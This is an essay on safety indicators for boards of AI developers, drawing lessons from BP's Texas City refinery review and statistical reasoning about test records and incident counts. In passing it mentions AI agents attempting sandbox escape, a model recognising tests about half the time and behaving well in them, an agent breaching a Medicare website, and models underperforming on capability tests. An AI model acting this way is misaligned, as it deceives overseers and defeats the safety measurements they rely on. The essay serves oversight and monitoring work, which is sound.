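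Some indicators both record past performance and help predict future performance. A failed alarm, for example, means that a safeguard has already failed, and it is also a sign that a worse accident could follow. Similarly, the time staff took to escalate past alarms suggests how quickly they would respond to the next one.

### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an outside review of its five American refineries. The resulting BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, interviewed more than 700 people. BP paid for the review, but *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* called it thorough, independent and credible.

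The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once. Before the explosion, BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety. Because those rates were improving, BP wrongly concluded that its process safety was acceptable. A developer would make a similar mistake if it took a drop in complaints about offensive chatbot answers as evidence that its agents could not escape from a test.

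BP's leading indicators looked much worse. At its Toledo refinery, 44 pressure safety valves were overdue for testing in 2001 and 54 in 2004. At Whiting in 2003, 534 critical alarm components and 100 relief valves were overdue. In mid-2005, BP's refining business had 2,378 unfinished safety actions, of which about 760 (almost 32%) were late. The panel concluded that BP had collected some of the right figures but apparently had not understood or accepted what they meant.

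From 1999 to 2005, managers sent a committee of BP's board annual reports that covered process safety. The reports described risks, including the condition of BP's plants, and what managers proposed to do about them. But the Baker panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP managed process safety and how well the company thought it did. The directors relied on what managers presented, and managers combined the refineries' results before formally reporting them for the whole refining and marketing division. If four of five equally sized refineries each have 2% of their inspections overdue and the other has 40%, the average is 9.6%, which doesn't reveal that one refinery is in serious trouble.

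The panel also thought BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses. It did not settle whether executives had failed to receive warning signs from individual refineries or had failed to respond to them effectively. The panel's findings show that a company can measure one kind of safety well and badly misjudge another. They don't prove that better indicators would have prevented the explosion, because the panel's terms of reference excluded its causes. The US Department of Energy (2007) issued an advisory about the lessons because it considered them relevant to its own facilities.

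### What a clean record proves

If a developer gives an agent 300 independent test tasks and the agent never tries to break out of its sandbox, a director can be 95% confident that the rate of such attempts is no higher than about 1%.

More generally, after *n* independent trials without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about:

3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the formula for audit samples, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

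A bound of 1% is weak for a model in heavy use. If the developer's agents carry out a million similar tasks a day, 300 clean tests are compatible with up to 10,000 escape attempts a day. To bring the bound down to one attempt a day, the developer would need three million clean tests. Calendar years give even weaker evidence. A developer that has gone ten years without a catastrophe has ruled out only an annual risk above about 26%. (The exact formula gives this figure, since 3/*n* is inaccurate for small numbers.)

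The bound also assumes that staff would notice every incident. If they would notice only half, the bound doubles, so 300 trials with no noticed incidents are consistent with a rate of up to 2%. A similar problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested. Rodriguez (2026) says in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. If a model recognised half of its tests and always behaved well in those, only 150 of the 300 trials could reveal an incident, and the bound would again be 2%. The two problems together would raise the bound to 4%.

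Repeated tests may also not be independent. If a tester writes ten requests and rewords each one 30 times, the results probably provide much less information than 300 independent trials would.

The rule of three also assumes that every trial has the same chance of an incident, which may not hold when developers change models frequently. Suppose the 300 tests covered three successive models, with 100 tests each. If the newest model behaves differently, only its 100 tests count, and the upper bound on its incident rate is 3%. A model with an incident rate of 2% would pass all 100 tests 13% of the time, and an overseer who combined the three records would then wrongly conclude that its rate was at most 1%.

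A new model may also fail in ways the old tests don't cover, however many times it passes them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff access to a model it had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, so the company paused access and built new evaluations.

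Managers may object that restarting the count after every minor update wastes good evidence. This is reasonable if the new version is similar to the old one, which they could show by repeating a random sample of the old tests and explaining what changed in training. After a major change, such as letting the model work alone for days instead of minutes, the board should restart the count.

### Why reported incidents can rise as safety improves

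Most large developers will have some incidents, but the number they count depends on how hard staff look. In this invented example, the company becomes both safer and better at detecting problems.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 60 |
| Share detected | 20% | 60% |
| Incidents reported | 20 | 36 |

The true number of incidents fell by 40%, but the board sees an 80% rise because monitoring improved. If directors respond by criticising the monitoring team, they give it a reason to find less next year. The opposite case is more dangerous, because a company whose monitoring gets worse can report fewer incidents while having more of them.

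Directors can correct the count of reported incidents if they know the detection rate. For example, if 36 incidents are reported and the detection rate is 60%, the true number is 60. One way to estimate the rate is to stage incidents without telling the monitoring team. If the team catches 30 out of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The true number of incidents could then be from about 49 to 78. This range may be too low, because staged incidents are often easier to spot than real ones.

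Staff can also estimate the monitors' detection rate from real incidents that were discovered in other ways. If employees and customers reported 20 incidents and the monitors had independently caught 12 of them, the detection rate was about 60%. This method misses incidents that are hard for everyone to notice, so it too will probably make the company look safer than it is.

Companies should also count incidents by the date they happened and revise old figures when they find more. OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare website in June, but the company found the breach later by reviewing old runs. If a company counts incidents by the date of discovery, a thorough search makes the current quarter look worse, while the quarter in which the incidents happened still looks clean.

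An incident count also needs to be compared with the amount of use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's daily use of coding agents in October at $2,400, up 62% from September. If total use had grown by as much and incidents had risen by 40%, incidents per dollar of use would have fallen by about 14%. The board should see both the count and the rate, since a lower rate doesn't help the people affected by the extra incidents.

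### What safety staffing figures can show

Developers sometimes publish how much work they put into safety. OpenAI reported in November that its "documented workweeks" on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any of its other major research areas. It attributed the rise to new hires and existing researchers moving into the area, and said growth picked up significantly after the Hugging Face attack.

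OpenAI's 77% figure is the increase in the total amount of recorded work, which can grow without anyone working longer. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, wrongly reported that safety staff were working 77% longer each week, which would turn a 40-hour week into one of 71 hours.

An input measure like this can show whether a company has kept a promise to assign more people, and can reveal neglect. A board would have good reason to worry if a developer doubled its releases while halving its safety staff. OpenAI's figure suggests that it responded to a serious incident by reassigning people as well as making announcements. But the figure measures effort, so it can't show that the risk fell.

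New hires and reassigned researchers make the increase in effort hard to judge. Suppose recorded work rises from 100 workweeks a month to 177, with 40 of the extra weeks coming from new hires and 37 from researchers who moved from other work. The new hires get half as much done as experienced staff, and each takes up a day a week of an experienced colleague's time. The researchers who moved get 70% as much done while they learn the subject. Useful work then rises to the equivalent of about 138 of the original workweeks, an increase of 38% rather than 77%. The gap should narrow as people gain experience, provided they stay.

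Moving people to one kind of work also takes them away from another. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites an unnamed person who said that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August. If some of them had been keeping safeguards running in the company's products, the number of people working on security would have risen while other safety work lost staff. A board should ask what the reassigned engineers did before and who does that work now.

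A 77% rise in documented safety work doesn't show the starting point or safety's share of all research. Going from 10 workweeks to 17.7 is the same percentage increase as going from 1,000 to 1,770. A company that starts keeping better records will also appear to do more work. The field as a whole has grown from a small base. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and six times as many by 2025, yet safety was still a small fraction of AI research.

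AI agents make the human workweek a less stable unit of measurement. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A safety researcher might therefore have achieved more in a week in September than in January. Any gain would depend on the work, since the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that an increase in measurable research activity doesn't by itself show that science is progressing faster, and the same caution applies to safety research.

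OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. A headcount omits coding agents and computing power, which researchers evidently value highly. To judge whether a safety team has enough resources, a director could ask for its computing budget and a list of the work it postponed for lack of people or computing power.

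### What happens when an indicator becomes a target

Directors who find a useful indicator may want to tie managers' bonuses to it. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why this can backfire even if nobody cheats. When an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, a bonus for those tasks draws time away from the others.

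Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week equally between repairing known flaws and searching for unknown ones. In 20 hours she makes the ten most important repairs, each of which adds 2 points of safety. Her searching adds 15 points on average, for a total of 35. The company then introduces a bonus for each repair, and she spends 36 hours on repairs. She completes 18, but the extra eight are minor and add 1 point each, and her four hours of searching add only 3 points. She now makes 80% more repairs, but the total has fallen to 31 points.

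Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better with a weak bonus, or a fixed salary, if an important part of the job is hard to measure. The employer can also give the measurable and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. For example, one engineer could earn a bonus for repairs while another, on a fixed salary, searches for unknown flaws.

BP's experience fits this argument. The company emphasised personal safety, which was easy to measure, and improved it significantly, but it did not emphasise process safety as much.

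Staff can also improve an indicator without doing the work behind it. They can postpone a deadline, split one large repair into five small ones, or replace a difficult evaluation with a quick one. The Baker panel's consultants found that staff at BP's Carson refinery closed safety audit actions once they had a plan, before they had carried it out. Indiana regulators alleged in 2006 that BP's Whiting refinery had not addressed three findings from a 2003 audit, although its tracking data indicated that it had. Neither example proves that anyone meant to deceive, but the figures would still have misled a director who read them.

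Managers still need to face some consequences for safety performance. BP's internal auditors reported in 2005 that there appeared to be little consequence for failing to complete safety actions, and the backlog was large. A board could require managers to explain a bad figure and fix the cause, without paying them for a good one. It should punish only people who falsify figures or ignore what they show.

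### A panel of indicators for a board

The panel below is small enough for a safety committee to discuss at each meeting. Someone other than the managers it covers should collect the figures, and internal auditors should check a sample of them.

| Indicator | Definition | Source | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Highest score on a fixed set of tests by any model in use, including internal models | Evaluators' full reports | A model may underperform, or the tests may become too easy to distinguish between models. |
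| Overdue repairs | Share of serious safety problems open past their original deadline, and the age of the oldest | Findings from audits, tests and incidents | Staff may close a problem before fixing it, or may not look for new ones. |
| Monitored internal use | Share of agents' working hours covered by a functioning monitor, with the number of unmonitored hours | Computing records, compared with the monitors' logs | A monitor may be running but fail to recognise a problem. |
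| Detection rate | Share of staged incidents that monitors or staff catch | Exercises run by people who did not build the monitors | Real incidents may be harder to detect. |
| Escalation time | Median and longest time from detection to telling someone who can stop the work | Alarm logs and incident records | It leaves out problems that nobody detected and alarms that staff wrongly dismissed. |
| Finished evaluations | Share of planned tests completed and reported before the release decision | The dated test plan and the minutes of the decision | Staff can reach 100% by planning fewer tests. |
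| Serious incidents and near misses | Number, and rate per million agent hours, by the date they happened | Monitors, staff reports and outside complaints | Better detection raises the count. |

The definitions include some totals as well as percentages because a percentage can improve while the danger grows. Suppose agents' working hours rise from 100,000 a month to 300,000, and the monitored share rises from 80% to 90%. Unmonitored hours would still rise from 20,000 to 30,000. The committee should also see separate figures for each major team or product, because a good overall average can conceal poor results in one of them, as it could at BP.

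Each indicator needs a threshold that triggers action. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes linking two kinds of indicators. Key risk indicators measure sources of danger, mainly a model's capabilities but also outside trends such as criminals' use of AI. Key control indicators measure whether safeguards are strong enough to keep the remaining risk below the level the company has agreed to accept.

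Suppose a company will accept a 0.1% chance that any one attempt to misuse its model succeeds. If 10% of attempts would succeed without safeguards, the safeguards must stop 99% of those. If a more capable model raises the unprotected success rate to 20%, they must stop 99.5%. Safeguards that still stopped only 99% would let 0.2% of attempts succeed, twice the accepted risk. The unprotected success rates are hard to estimate, so directors should ask to see how the required safeguard performance changes with less favourable estimates.

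Developers' published policies seldom define usable indicators. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer a score of 6% for its control indicators. The developer's policy included a promise of "rigorous security protocols" but no definition of "rigorous". The developer already scored each risk out of 64 before and after applying safeguards, so it could have created a usable indicator by setting a maximum for the score after safeguards.

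A board should agree on its thresholds before it sees the first figures and keep the definitions fixed for at least a year. If managers need to change a definition, they should report figures under both the old and new versions for two quarters. A regulator could ask several developers for the same set of indicators, and New York's DIGIT may be able to do so under its power to add reporting requirements. A regulator should compare each company mainly with its own past, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will report more incidents than one that does little monitoring.
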